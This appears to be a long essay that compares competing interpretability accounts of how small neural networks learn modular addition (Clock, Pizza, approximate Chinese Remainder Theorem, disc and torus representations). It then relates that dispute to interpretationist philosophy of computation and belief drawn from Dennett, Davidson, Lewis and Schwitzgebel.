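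When the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza and gradient symmetricity only to rule out the Clock. Any weighted sum of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). If a network starts by adding the embeddings, its neurons' inputs therefore contain this factor, however the neurons process them afterwards. This is why Zhong and colleagues rely on distance irrelevance and define the Pizza by the pattern in its logits, not by its exact circuit.

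By that definition, a network with strong companion circles could fail to count as a Pizza even though its neurons average and double in the same way. The measures may also sort networks less reliably than the two examples suggest. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later recalculated both on many networks, using every possible triple for gradient symmetricity, and found that neither measure always separates uniform from learned attention.

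### Between Pizza and Clock

Model A and Model B are the two ends of a continuous range. Zhong and colleagues trained networks in between by mixing learned and uniform attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the table of learned attention weights, J is a table of ones, and α is the attention rate. Attention is uniform at α = 0 and standard at α = 1. One set of trained networks had a width of 128, meaning each embedding had 128 numbers, and another had widths from 32 to 512. Each network's attention rate was chosen at random.

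Among the networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly produced Pizzas and high rates mostly produced Clocks. Wider networks remained Pizzas up to a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary layers being able to do more in a wider network, while an attention weight is still a single number. Their explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it separately. The shift from Pizzas to Clocks also appeared when they replaced ReLU with GELU, gave the two inputs separate embeddings or added an equals sign.

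Following the trend further, they trained networks of width 1024 with full attention. After several tries, they found one with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. This shows that a network with learned attention need not become a Clock, though one success after several tries is weak evidence of how often this happens. In another network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

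The paper describes the change from one algorithm to the other as sharp but continuous enough to suggest that some networks are hybrids. Such a network could run the Pizza on some circles and the Clock on others, adding their logits at the end. Zhong and colleagues propose this as a possibility but do not confirm it by analyzing a hybrid. If hybrids exist, the question of which algorithm a network runs may have a clear answer only for each circle separately.

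A small design change can also matter in networks without attention. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of simple network, each with one layer of ReLU neurons. One kind added the embeddings of a and b, and the other joined them into one longer list. The networks that joined the embeddings had very high distance irrelevance and were more likely to have non-circular embeddings. One of them with circular embeddings produced logits that resembled the Clock's but did not match them, and the paper does not explain this network.

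### Networks without circles

Most of the networks in the study had embeddings that did not count as circular. Zhong and colleagues took the first four principal components of each embedding and calculated how much of each component's strength came from its strongest frequency. They called the average of these four shares circularity, and counted an embedding as circular if it scored at least 99.5 percent. Model A and Model B both scored around 99.8 percent, but only 34.31 percent of the one-layer transformers met the threshold. The proportion was 9.95 percent for transformers with two layers, 11.55 percent for three and 6.08 percent for four.

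In one network that failed the threshold, the first component arranged the numbers roughly along a line. In another, the first three components formed a Lissajous-like curve, the looping figure traced when each axis follows a wave of a different frequency. The threshold is strict, so a network can fail it and still use something close to circles. Some networks without circular embeddings also had the low distance irrelevance and high gradient symmetricity of a Pizza.

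*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that trained embeddings form either circles or grids, and that networks with circles have higher average accuracy on unseen sums. Its networks trained for 2,000 passes, a tenth as many as Zhong and colleagues used, so the grids might have changed with more training. Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues compared were non-circular, so a network can have perfect test accuracy without passing their test for circles. They left analyzing the non-circular networks to future work, so their evidence for the Clock and the Pizza comes mainly from the minority of networks that were circular.

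## The case that Clock and Pizza networks run one algorithm

Zhong and colleagues distinguish Clocks from Pizzas mainly by their logits. McCracken and colleagues looked at the neurons instead, in transformers and MLPs with one to four layers, and concluded that all these networks use one procedure, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem (aCRT). In their view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one part of it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that even this part is the same in both kinds of transformer, and that the Clock does not occur naturally. The aCRT could correctly describe all these networks even if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' stronger claim is wrong.

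### The exact theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us break a sum with a large modulus into sums with smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 10 + 3 modulo 12 from the remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Dividing 10 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 3 by 3 leaves 0, so the answer must leave 1 when divided by 3. It must therefore be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing 10 by 4 leaves 2, and dividing 3 by 4 leaves 3. These add up to 5, which leaves 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The only number on both lists is 1, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12.

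The theorem guarantees a single answer if the smaller moduli have no common factor. Splitting 12 into 2 and 6 would not work, because 1 and 7 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 or by 6.

Mathematicians call a set such as {1, 4, 7, 10}, whose members all leave the same remainder when divided by 3, a coset. A wave can pick out a coset by placing all its members at the same point on a circle. On the 12-hour clock, a wave of frequency 4 moves 120° per step, so 1, 4, 7 and 10 share a point. At frequency 3, the numbers 1, 5 and 9 share a point. A network with these two circles could therefore find the answer by favoring the candidates at the right point on both circles.

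McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to do this when the modulus has suitable factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that fitted the factors, alongside others that did not, and the neurons looked much the same whether or not their frequency fitted. Networks also learn addition just as well modulo 59 or 113, which are prime and so have no suitable factors.

### Approximate cosets

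In an example from McCracken and colleagues, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers when the modulus is 66, so numbers with the same remainder after division by 6 land on the same point of the circle. With modulus 67, no two numbers share a point, but numbers 6 apart are next to each other on the circle, about 5° apart, because 6 × 11 is one short of 67. A neuron that responds strongly to one of them responds almost as strongly to the other. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such neighbors an approximate coset.

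The circles of Zhong and colleagues' Model A show how this narrows down an answer. The modulus is 59, and the right answer to 40 + 30 is 11. At frequency 17, numbers 7 apart are neighbors, because 7 × 17 = 119 is one more than two full turns of 59. At frequency 3, numbers 20 apart are neighbors, and at frequency 44, numbers 4 apart. Taking two neighbors on each side of 11 gives these candidates:

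| Frequency | Candidates near the right answer |
|---|---|
| 17 | 56, 4, 11, 18, 25 |
| 3 | 30, 50, 11, 31, 51 |
| 44 | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 |

Only 11 appears in every row. The network itself adds up scores that decline gradually with distance on each circle, rather than using lists that stop after two neighbors. If the three circles counted equally, 11 would score 3, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 31 and 50, would score about 1.94.

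To compare neurons of different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues rename the numbers. For a neuron of frequency 17, the number 7 becomes 1, 14 becomes 2, and so on around the circle. The new names still add correctly, since 7 + 14 = 21 becomes 1 + 2 = 3, but the neuron's wave now has frequency 1. After this renaming, neurons from Model A, Model B and an MLP look nearly identical.

Their general description of such a neuron, which they call a simple neuron, has the preactivation

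cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where the phases φ and φ′ determine which values of a and b excite the neuron most. Its output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + φ + φ′), so it favors the sum of the two numbers it responds to best. The doubled angles that Yip and colleagues found are the case where φ and φ′ are equal.

The aCRT is a template in which the network uses a small number of frequencies, has a group of simple neurons with different phases at each frequency, and adds up their outputs. The template does not specify how a group turns a and b into a score for a + b, and the Clock and the Pizza differ in that step.

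The aCRT template is also easy to satisfy. By definition, an approximate coset can be a run of any length, up to the full set of numbers. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons activate only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that every sinusoidal function would satisfy the theorem. Finding sinusoidal functions in a network is therefore almost enough to conclude that it fits the template. The template still excludes some networks, such as one that stores each answer separately.

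Some of the evidence is hard to count in favor of the aCRT for the same reason. In networks trained on addition modulo 66, McCracken and colleagues found a preference for frequencies that form exact cosets, which they call strong evidence for the aCRT. In 100,000 MLPs trained modulo 91 (7 × 13), they found no such preference, and they call this strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Both results give the aCRT little support because it predicts neither in advance.

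Third, the MLPs that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have also learned frequency 1 or 4. Numbers close together at frequency 1 are also fairly close at frequency 2, so the two circles together rule out fewer wrong answers than two unrelated circles would. This resembles the exact theorem's requirement that the smaller moduli have no common factor.

### How many frequencies a network needs

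McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies are enough. A wrong answer is a serious competitor only if it lies close to the right one on every circle at once. Each additional random frequency makes that coincidence rarer by a roughly constant factor, while the number of wrong answers is only p − 1. The number of frequencies needed therefore grows with the logarithm of p. Their condition for m frequencies is

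m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here ρ is the desired probability of success, and δ is the lead the right answer must have, as a fraction of its score. For p = 59, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 8.16 and the denominator is 2.45, so m must exceed 3.3. Four random frequencies should give at least an even chance that the right answer, with a score of 4, leads every wrong one by more than 0.4. For p = 4,013, the same ρ and δ require seven frequencies.

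The derivation approximates cosines with parabolas and treats the possible frequencies as a continuous range, so it gives an estimate, not a strict guarantee. The estimate still fits the trained networks well. The number of learned frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus, in transformers for moduli from 7 to 4,013 and in MLPs for moduli from 3 to 4,999. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a related workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports that the growth is nearly identical with learned and uniform attention.

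In Zhong and colleagues' account, both the Clock and the Pizza add up scores from several circles, so both would need more circles as p increases. This shared growth in the number of circles therefore does not show that the two kinds of transformer handle each circle in the same way.

The estimate also assumes that every circle contributes equally, with the Clock's score of cos w(a + b − c). In Model A, which is a Pizza, the right answer to 0 + 26 would get a total of only about 0.9 from the three main circles, instead of 3. A Pizza may therefore need more frequencies than the estimate suggests for the right answer to have a comfortable lead on every sum.

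An MLP with a single layer of neurons and no learned embedding does not follow the logarithmic pattern. It uses every available frequency, which is 29 for p = 59. Adding a learned embedding or a second layer of neurons reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered this shift but do not know why it happens, and they leave open whether the two kinds of network learn something significantly different.

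### Replacing neurons with waves

The most direct evidence for simple neurons comes from an experiment in which McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the preactivations in trained networks, replaced the preactivations with those waves, and checked whether the network still answered every sum correctly. They trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and counted a combination as a success only if all ten kept 100 percent accuracy.

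In MLPs with up to four layers, the replacement worked for a large share of the combinations with only separate waves in a and b. In transformers, separate waves fitted the first layer of neurons well but were not enough for later layers, which also contained waves in a + b. When the replacement could use both kinds of wave in those layers, it again preserved accuracy for a large share of the combinations.

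This is a problem for the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it. In their version, attention multiplies the features of a and b, so the first layer of neurons should already receive waves in a + b. If researchers can replace those inputs with separate waves in a and b and the network still gets every sum right, the network does not depend on attention to add the angles.

It is less of a problem for Nanda and colleagues, whose main network computed most of the products in its MLP. They fitted products of waves to the neurons' outputs, after ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted separate waves to the preactivations, before ReLU. Both fits can be good for the same neuron, because applying ReLU to a sum of waves gives an output that includes their products.

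The close fit to the preactivations is better evidence that the neurons carry sinusoids than the preserved accuracy after replacement is. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* includes a proof that an idealized network with enough neurons can reach perfect accuracy using square waves, which jump between two values, so replacing a smooth wave with a square one might also leave the answers intact.

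Some neurons also don't fit the simple neuron model. In networks with 512 neurons, some preactivations contain a weaker second frequency, though this becomes rarer in wider networks. About a quarter of the MLPs trained modulo 91 had neurons that combined several multiples of one frequency. In the network that McCracken and colleagues tested, removing these neurons hardly affected accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues left networks without circular embeddings for future work, and McCracken and colleagues believe they can explain these too. They think the embeddings do contain circles, which don't appear when the plotted components have different frequencies. In an MLP trained modulo 91, the first two principal components of the embedding both had frequency 35, and plotting one against the other gave a circle. The third had frequency 8, so plotting it against the first gave a looping curve.

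This explains the looping curves but not all of the non-circular networks. Zhong and colleagues' circularity score measures how purely each component follows any single frequency. Components with frequencies 35 and 8 would pass if each were pure, so the networks that failed must have had components that mixed frequencies or were not periodic.

### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues start from the simple neuron and ask what shape the preactivations form when all neurons of one frequency are taken together. The answer depends on the phases. If each neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, its preactivation can be rewritten as

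cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

The phase differs between neurons, but the two sums in parentheses are the same for all of them. Every neuron's preactivation therefore depends on a and b only through these sums, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Plotted as points, the sums for all pairs of a and b fill a disc.

If the two phases differ independently from neuron to neuron, the preactivations contain cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb as four separate numbers. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where one angle stands for a and the other for b. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together projects the torus onto the disc.

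Projecting the torus onto the disc can lose information. On the 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both land at the center of the disc, but they are different points on the torus, (0.87, 0.5, −0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87, −0.5, −0.87). A network with a torus can in principle answer both from a single circle, while a network with a disc needs information from outside that circle.

The Clock would produce a third shape. If attention had already added the angles, all the points would lie on the rim of a circle, and pairs with the same sum would land at the same point. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the neurons are simple. The proof follows almost directly from the definition of a simple neuron, which receives separate waves in a and b but no products of them. The case against the Clock therefore depends on whether neurons in real networks are simple.

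To find out, they downloaded the two models that Zhong and colleagues had published as their main examples and applied principal component analysis to the neurons of one frequency in each. In both models, two components explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points filled a disc. A Clock's points would have formed a circle with nothing inside it. The variance alone could not exclude a Clock, because a circle also fits in two dimensions. Model B, the supposed Clock, had the Pizza's shape at the stage where the two algorithms should differ most.

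This is the strongest piece of evidence for the one-algorithm view because it comes from the network that Zhong and colleagues used to illustrate the Clock. By contrast, an MLP that joins the two embeddings into one longer list needed four components of about 25 percent each, as expected for a torus.

The neurons of Model B also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the logits must also depend on the distance between a and b, which is the pattern Zhong and colleagues had used to define the Pizza. The inference is weak because contributions from different neurons can cancel in the logits. Zhong and colleagues examined the logits of correct answers directly and saw no such pattern in Model B.

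### Comparing hundreds of networks

Two published models might be unusual, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many more. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If a neuron's phases for the two inputs are equal, that pair has a = b. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons peaked at or near such pairs, while in MLPs with joined embeddings the peaks were spread widely.

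The paper measures the difference between architectures with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero if they are identical. The distance between transformers with learned and uniform attention was 0.034 when comparing the peak of each neuron's activity and 0.021 when comparing its center. Both kinds of transformer were between 0.17 and 0.21 from the MLPs with joined embeddings. The main text gives slightly different values for the two transformers, 0.024 and 0.018, and mentions 703 networks in total where the appendix has 703 of each kind. Neither discrepancy changes the pattern. The two kinds of transformer are similar in this respect, though the small difference between them is statistically significant.

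However, the method assumes that neurons are simple and looks only at where they are most active. If a neuron also received a wave in a + b, as in a Clock, it could still peak at the same pair, so the method could miss that wave.

In a separate test, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked for holes in the shapes. A circle has one loop, a disc has none, and a torus has two loops and encloses a hollow space. They used software that detects these features in a cloud of points, and applied it to networks with one, two and three layers, with 100 random starts for each. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer mostly had discs, and the MLPs with joined embeddings had tori. In later layers and the logits, circles appeared in all three kinds of network. The software sometimes reported a disc in the logits too, but it had missed a small hole in every case they checked by hand.

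According to the workshop abstract on unifying the interpretations, every transformer contains both algorithms. It describes the first-layer neurons as Pizza neurons, and the waves in a + b in later layers and in the logits as Clock interactions. This fits Yip and colleagues' main network, which is a Pizza network internally but has logits like a Clock network's.

### Signs of a remaining difference

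The appendix to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' paper contains evidence that transformers with learned attention differ from those with uniform attention. When they recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, the MMD between the two kinds of transformer was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity but only 0.208 for distance irrelevance.

They label the first of these differences "very strong" in their table, but conclude in the text beside it that the two kinds of transformer are very close to each other under all metrics. They also conclude that both are far from vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with the main text, where both have the disc that vector addition produces.

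Networks that compute in similar ways can still have an MMD of 0.775, because MMD reflects how easily one can tell two groups apart, and tightly packed groups can be easy to tell apart even if their values are close. MLPs that add the embeddings have an MMD of 1.27 from transformers with uniform attention, even though both combine the inputs by adding vectors. The 0.775 result shows that learned attention detectably changes how the network treats its two inputs, but we need to look inside the network to see what it does.

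Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that in transformers with learned attention, some first-layer neurons receive a wave in a + b in addition to the separate waves in a and b, all at the same frequency. They observed the corresponding activity only with learned attention. Producing the additional wave requires multiplying features of a and b, which is the step that defines the Clock. They describe attention as a non-linear layer too weak to give every neuron this wave.

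So a pure Clock may not occur naturally, but part of one does, as in Nanda and colleagues' main network. Even when two components explain more than 99 percent of the variance in a group of neurons, a few of those neurons can carry something else, and the remaining variance could still matter for the sums where the disc is least informative.

Zhong and colleagues' circle-isolation tests give some reason to think that it does. Model A failed at particular distances between a and b, and Model B did not. If Model B were a Pizza like Model A, it should have had similar weak spots. The products from attention could explain why it did not, but so could companion circles like those in Yip and colleagues' networks. Removing only the waves in a + b from Model B's first-layer neurons and then repeating circle isolation would help decide between these explanations.

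Research from 2026 still treats the Clock and the Pizza as distinct. Sager and colleagues tested their MLPs for addition modulo 31 against both. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in the networks from their three main training methods and above 0.97 in the rest, far from the Pizza's range. The two formulas overlap so much that each fits the other's logits fairly well, so the researchers also used a better test, adding the Pizza's terms to the Clock's formula. This improved the fit by at most 0.0012 in the trained networks, compared with 0.19 for an artificial Pizza.

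These MLPs receive the two inputs side by side, like the networks in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus. A torus does not favor pairs that are close together, so it would also produce high distance irrelevance. Sager and colleagues' result therefore rules out Pizzas without showing that the networks are Clocks. The Clock's formula explained only 42 to 68 percent of the variance in the logits for most of their training methods.

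### Shared shapes and shared processes

*The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, another workshop abstract, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, argues that the Clock and Pizza circuits have the same geometry and topology and are "thus equivalent representations". Even if they are, the networks could still run different algorithms, because the shape of a representation shows how a network arranges the possible inputs at one stage, but not what the next stage does with them.

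Two networks whose first-layer preactivations have the same shape could still compute their answers differently. Both could place the pair (10, 3) at the same point of a disc. One could then double the angle with neurons spread evenly around the circle, as in Yip and colleagues' account, while the other could have memorized which answer belongs to each region of the disc. Moving the point slightly could then affect their answers quite differently. To show that two networks share a process, researchers have to change the internal state of each and compare the effects. The evidence from discs and tori consists of observations. McCracken and colleagues' replacement tests do intervene, but they only test whether the neurons carry waves.

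Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not require identical shapes. They count networks with a torus as following the same universal pattern as those with a disc, because the disc is a projection of the torus. But the two shapes are not topologically equivalent, and the difference matters for a pair such as 1 and 7 on the 12-hour clock. Their view therefore relies on a similarity more general than geometry.

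They suggest that this is a single mapping from the torus to the circle, which each architecture breaks into different steps. The mapping takes the angles wa and wb to the angle w(a + b). Any network that places its inputs on one circle and its answers on another must compute this mapping to get the sums right, because it is modular addition expressed in angles. Zhong and colleagues used "algorithm" to mean how each network breaks the mapping into steps.

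McCracken and colleagues define a model's algorithm as a strategy realized across the whole network, and in an appendix they place the aCRT at Marr's computational level. Zhong and colleagues placed the difference between the networks at the level of the algorithm, so to that extent both groups could be right. But the aCRT is more than a claim that the networks add correctly, because it specifies waves, a small number of frequencies and a way of combining them.

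### The universality hypothesis

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider this question important for interpretability. If small networks trained on the same sums could learn unrelated circuits, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task, and finding them all could be hopeless. They argue that their results make it possible again that the universality hypothesis is true, because the networks of Zhong and colleagues are no longer evidence against it. They also propose a more precise version of the hypothesis, in which networks learn either one universal shape or linear projections of it.

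McCracken and colleagues point out that researchers rarely say what has to be similar for the hypothesis to hold. It could be the features a network represents, the roles of its neurons, its circuits or its overall strategy. For modular addition, there is good evidence that networks share features. Someone who has analyzed one of these networks can expect to find waves in the next one, and probably only a handful of frequencies if the embedding is learned.

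Knowing that Model A and Model B both follow the aCRT would not tell a researcher which of them starts to fail when most of the embedding is removed. Predicting that would require knowing how each network combines the two points on a circle. McCracken and colleagues nonetheless conjecture that the shared strategy extends well beyond addition, and that networks trained on any group operation will use exact or approximate cosets. Group operations include modular addition and the reordering of lists. So far McCracken and colleagues have tested only modular addition, and they rely on other researchers' work for lists.

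## Interpretationism: the best interpretation settles what is computed

Someone could describe Model A as adding modulo 59, as following the aCRT or as running the Pizza. Interpretationists judge such descriptions by how well they help people predict the system, and deny that any further fact could make one correct.

Philosophers developed this view to explain beliefs. Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that a person believes something if the most predictive interpretation of that person includes the belief. In his view, beliefs are objective, but we can discern them only by using a certain strategy of prediction. He took something from both realism and interpretationism, but thought each too crude. Realists compare having a belief to having a virus, which is a matter of what is inside the person, while interpretationists compare it to having style or talent, where the answer depends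 partly on the questioner's interests.

Dennett also applied the idea to computation in a footnote to *Real Patterns* (1991). He describes two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but treat it as two different Turing machines (idealized computers), because they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says that the question of which Turing machine it really is has no answer.

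### The three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies of prediction. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores most of the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. To predict what the clock will do when it is pumped full of liquid helium, they have to return to the physical stance.

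Someone taking the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on them. A chess player can rule out most of an opponent's legal moves this way. Dennett accepts that predictions from physics are more reliable than those from design, which are more reliable than those from beliefs and desires. But the more reliable predictions usually take far more calculation.

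For a network trained on modular addition, the physical stance would mean tracking the electrical states of a chip. From the design stance, we can say that the network adds modulo 59 and predict that it will answer 11 to 40 + 30. We could also say that it wants to give the right answer and believes that 11 is right, but this doesn't help us predict anything new. Dennett rejects a similar interpretation of the lectern in his lecture room, on which the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. We could use this interpretation to predict correctly that the lectern will not move, but everyone already knew that it wouldn't.

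The dispute about the two networks therefore falls within Dennett's design stance, which allows descriptions at several levels of detail. A clockmaker can describe an alarm clock's gears without mentioning what metal they are made of. Saying that a network adds modulo 59 is like saying when the alarm will ring, while the Clock and the Pizza are closer to descriptions of the gears.

### When a pattern is real

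A determined interpreter can find order in almost anything, so Dennett needs a way to distinguish real patterns from imagined ones. In "Real Patterns", he prints frames of 900 dots that alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones, then adds random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, giving the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. In his noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that using the rule saves no space.

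The description must belong to a system that can describe every possible frame. "F" is a short name for one frame, but giving each possible frame its own name would require names as long as the list of dots.

Addition modulo 59 passes this test easily. Listing the 3,481 answers takes about 20,500 bits, since each is one of 59 numbers, while the rule for producing them fits on one short line. The same rule reproduces every answer that Model A and Model B give.

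The same data can contain real patterns at several levels. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. This rule predicts every cell perfectly. People who watch the grid soon notice gliders, groups of five cells that travel across it, and can predict roughly where a glider will go without calculating each cell. In principle, a grid of around 10 trillion cells can hold a chess-playing computer made of gliders and other such objects. Someone who recognized the computer could predict its next state by thinking about chess.

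Different processes can also produce the same pattern. Dennett makes a second set of striped frames by scattering black dots around five centers and then repeatedly sharpening the contrast. These stripes have slightly less regular edges than the first set, so a careful observer can tell the two processes apart. He argues that it can still be rational to ignore the difference and use the simplest description for both.

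### What the interpreter may know

Dennett's test doesn't specify which data the interpreter has to describe. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe that the speaker accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby, but doesn't know what the speaker means or believes. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson excludes detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions from the evidence, so the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. To do this, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and has mostly intelligible beliefs, which is called the principle of charity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson rejected behaviorism but still thought that the interpreter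 must ultimately rely on observing what speakers say and when.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allows much more evidence. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his history and how his physical states depend on one another. From these facts, the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis uses this setup to ask how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind and language, not to propose a practical method.

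Lewis's interpreter uses few of the facts about Karl's insides. Lewis argues that the principles connecting physical facts to beliefs must come from common sense, because principles that drew on further scientific findings would no longer be about what we ordinarily mean by belief. One principle is that the interpreter should assign Karl the beliefs he ought to have, given the evidence he has encountered. Another is that the assigned beliefs and desires should give Karl good reasons for the way he moves. Both principles depend mainly on Karl's history and behavior.

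Common sense helps less with algorithms because it includes no settled idea of what makes a network a Clock. Someone interpreting a network would need principles from computer science, and McCracken and colleagues disagree with Zhong and colleagues about those principles.

In a postscript, Lewis (1983) called his original statement of the problem unduly individualistic, because Karl is not a unique being. This matters for networks too, because Zhong and colleagues relied largely on Model B's resemblance to Nanda and colleagues' network, and an interpreter restricted to facts about Model B could not use that resemblance.

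### The behavior-only version

Interpretationism about computation comes in two versions, depending on the evidence it admits. In the behavior-only version, only inputs and outputs count. In the whole-system version, the interpreter may use every physical fact about the system, including its internal states and what happens when someone changes them. The argument for the behavior-only version runs as follows:

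1. A system computes whatever the best interpretation of it says it computes.
2. The best interpretation is the one that best predicts the admissible evidence, allowing for how long and how hard to use it is.
3. Only inputs and outputs are admissible evidence.
4. Model A and Model B give the same answer to each of the 3,481 possible questions.
5. The best interpretation of one is therefore also the best interpretation of the other, and "it adds modulo 59" predicts every answer with a very short rule.
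6. Both networks therefore compute addition modulo 59, and there is no further difference in what they compute.

Someone who accepts this argument can accept everything that Zhong and colleagues measured, but will treat the difference between Clock and Pizza as a matter of engineering. Dennett makes a similar point about spark plugs, since many different devices could fit the same socket and leave the engine running just as well. Model A could replace Model B in the same way, and so could a stored table of all 3,481 answers. On this version, what a system computes doesn't include its algorithm, so two systems can compute the same thing without what Zenon Pylyshyn calls "strong equivalence", which requires them to share an algorithm as well as a function.

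In premise 4, the output is only the highest-scoring candidate, because the two networks' logits differ. Premise 3, which restricts the evidence, is harder to defend. The restriction makes sense for Davidson, who wants to explain how people can understand one another without looking inside each other's heads. Researchers can look inside a network, so they would need another reason to ignore what they find there.

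### The whole-system version

The whole-system version keeps the first two premises and replaces the next two:

- 3*. Every physical fact about the system is admissible evidence, including its internal states and the effects of changing them.
- 4*. A description in which Model A and Model B add in different ways predicts these facts well enough to justify its extra detail.

If both premises are true, the networks add in different ways, but both still add modulo 59.

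Premise 4* is an empirical claim, and circle isolation provides some evidence for it. Someone who knows only that Model A adds could treat the errors it makes when restricted to a single circle as noise, while someone who interprets Model A as running the Pizza algorithm can predict where many of them will occur.

Dennett discusses a case much like this. Jones predicts a series of dots with a simple rule and accepts a high error rate, while Brown finds some order in the errors and makes better predictions with a more complicated rule. Dennett counts both patterns as real. Jones may do just as well as Brown overall because his rule is so much easier to use.

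We can estimate how much space the more detailed description saves for the logits. With one of Model A's circles isolated, the Pizza formula leaves less than 1 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with about 25 percent for the Clock formula. A full record would contain the formula and a list of its errors, and smaller errors take less space to list. The Pizza formula has only one more cosine than the Clock formula, and if the errors roughly follow a bell curve, it saves about 2.5 bits on each of the 205,379 logits, or around half a million bits in total.

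That makes the Pizza a good description of Model A, but premise 4* also requires Model B to differ. The Clock description fits Model B's results after circle isolation, but not the filled disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in its first layer of neurons. An interpretationist could drop the label "Clock" and look for a description that predicts both results, such as a disc with some additional products from attention.

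The whole-system version therefore doesn't automatically favor Zhong and colleagues. By Dennett's test, the aCRT and the Pizza could both be real patterns, and the choice between them would depend on whether we want to predict the next network or Model A's failures.

According to McAllister, Dennett's criteria for real patterns include projectability as well as economy of description. A projectable pattern continues to hold in new cases. Once a researcher has tested all 3,481 sums, there are no new inputs on which to test the intact network, so any further test of a description has to examine the network's internal states or change the network.

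### Superficialism about belief

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* presents a current view related to the behavior-only version. A superficialist about a property holds that readily observable facts alone determine whether something has it. Superficialists can disagree about which facts count as superficial. One might count a robot as a cat if it looks and acts enough like one, while another might require a cat's internal organs but not its DNA.

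Schwitzgebel classifies Dennett and Davidson as superficialists about belief, because in their accounts brain states matter only through their effects on behavior. An odd consequence is that a figure of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always behaved exactly like someone who believes this. Schwitzgebel assumes that such a figure is physically impossible, but the example shows how little internal structure matters on these views.

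His own account also counts conscious experience, such as a feeling of revulsion at the sight of the dungarees, and tendencies to draw conclusions or form intentions. It leaves out brain states and low-level architecture. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever kind of brain produces those tendencies.

Schwitzgebel defends this with a thought experiment about two friends. Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous. Jordan has all the same tendencies but a different internal architecture, so we might say that he "schmelieves" it. Schwitzgebel argues that we would soon want a word for what the two have in common, and that this word would be more useful than a separate word for each friend's state. He concludes that we should use "believe" for what they have in common.

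We already have such a word for what Model A and Model B both do, which is "add". But Schwitzgebel's argument depends on what people care about when they talk about beliefs, and he thinks they care about architecture only to the extent that it supports what someone does and feels. Interpretability researchers care about architecture for its own sake, and also because they want to know how a network will respond to changes. So they have a use for the words "Clock" and "Pizza" too, if the words pick out a real difference. Schwitzgebel objects to defining belief by the architecture that humans happen to have, since that would rule out aliens and machines in advance, but he doesn't object to research on internal architecture.

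### Dependence on the observer

Interpretationism seems to make computation depend on the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection against Dennett's account of belief. If Martians could predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles, they would not need to attribute beliefs to us, so from their point of view we might not have any.

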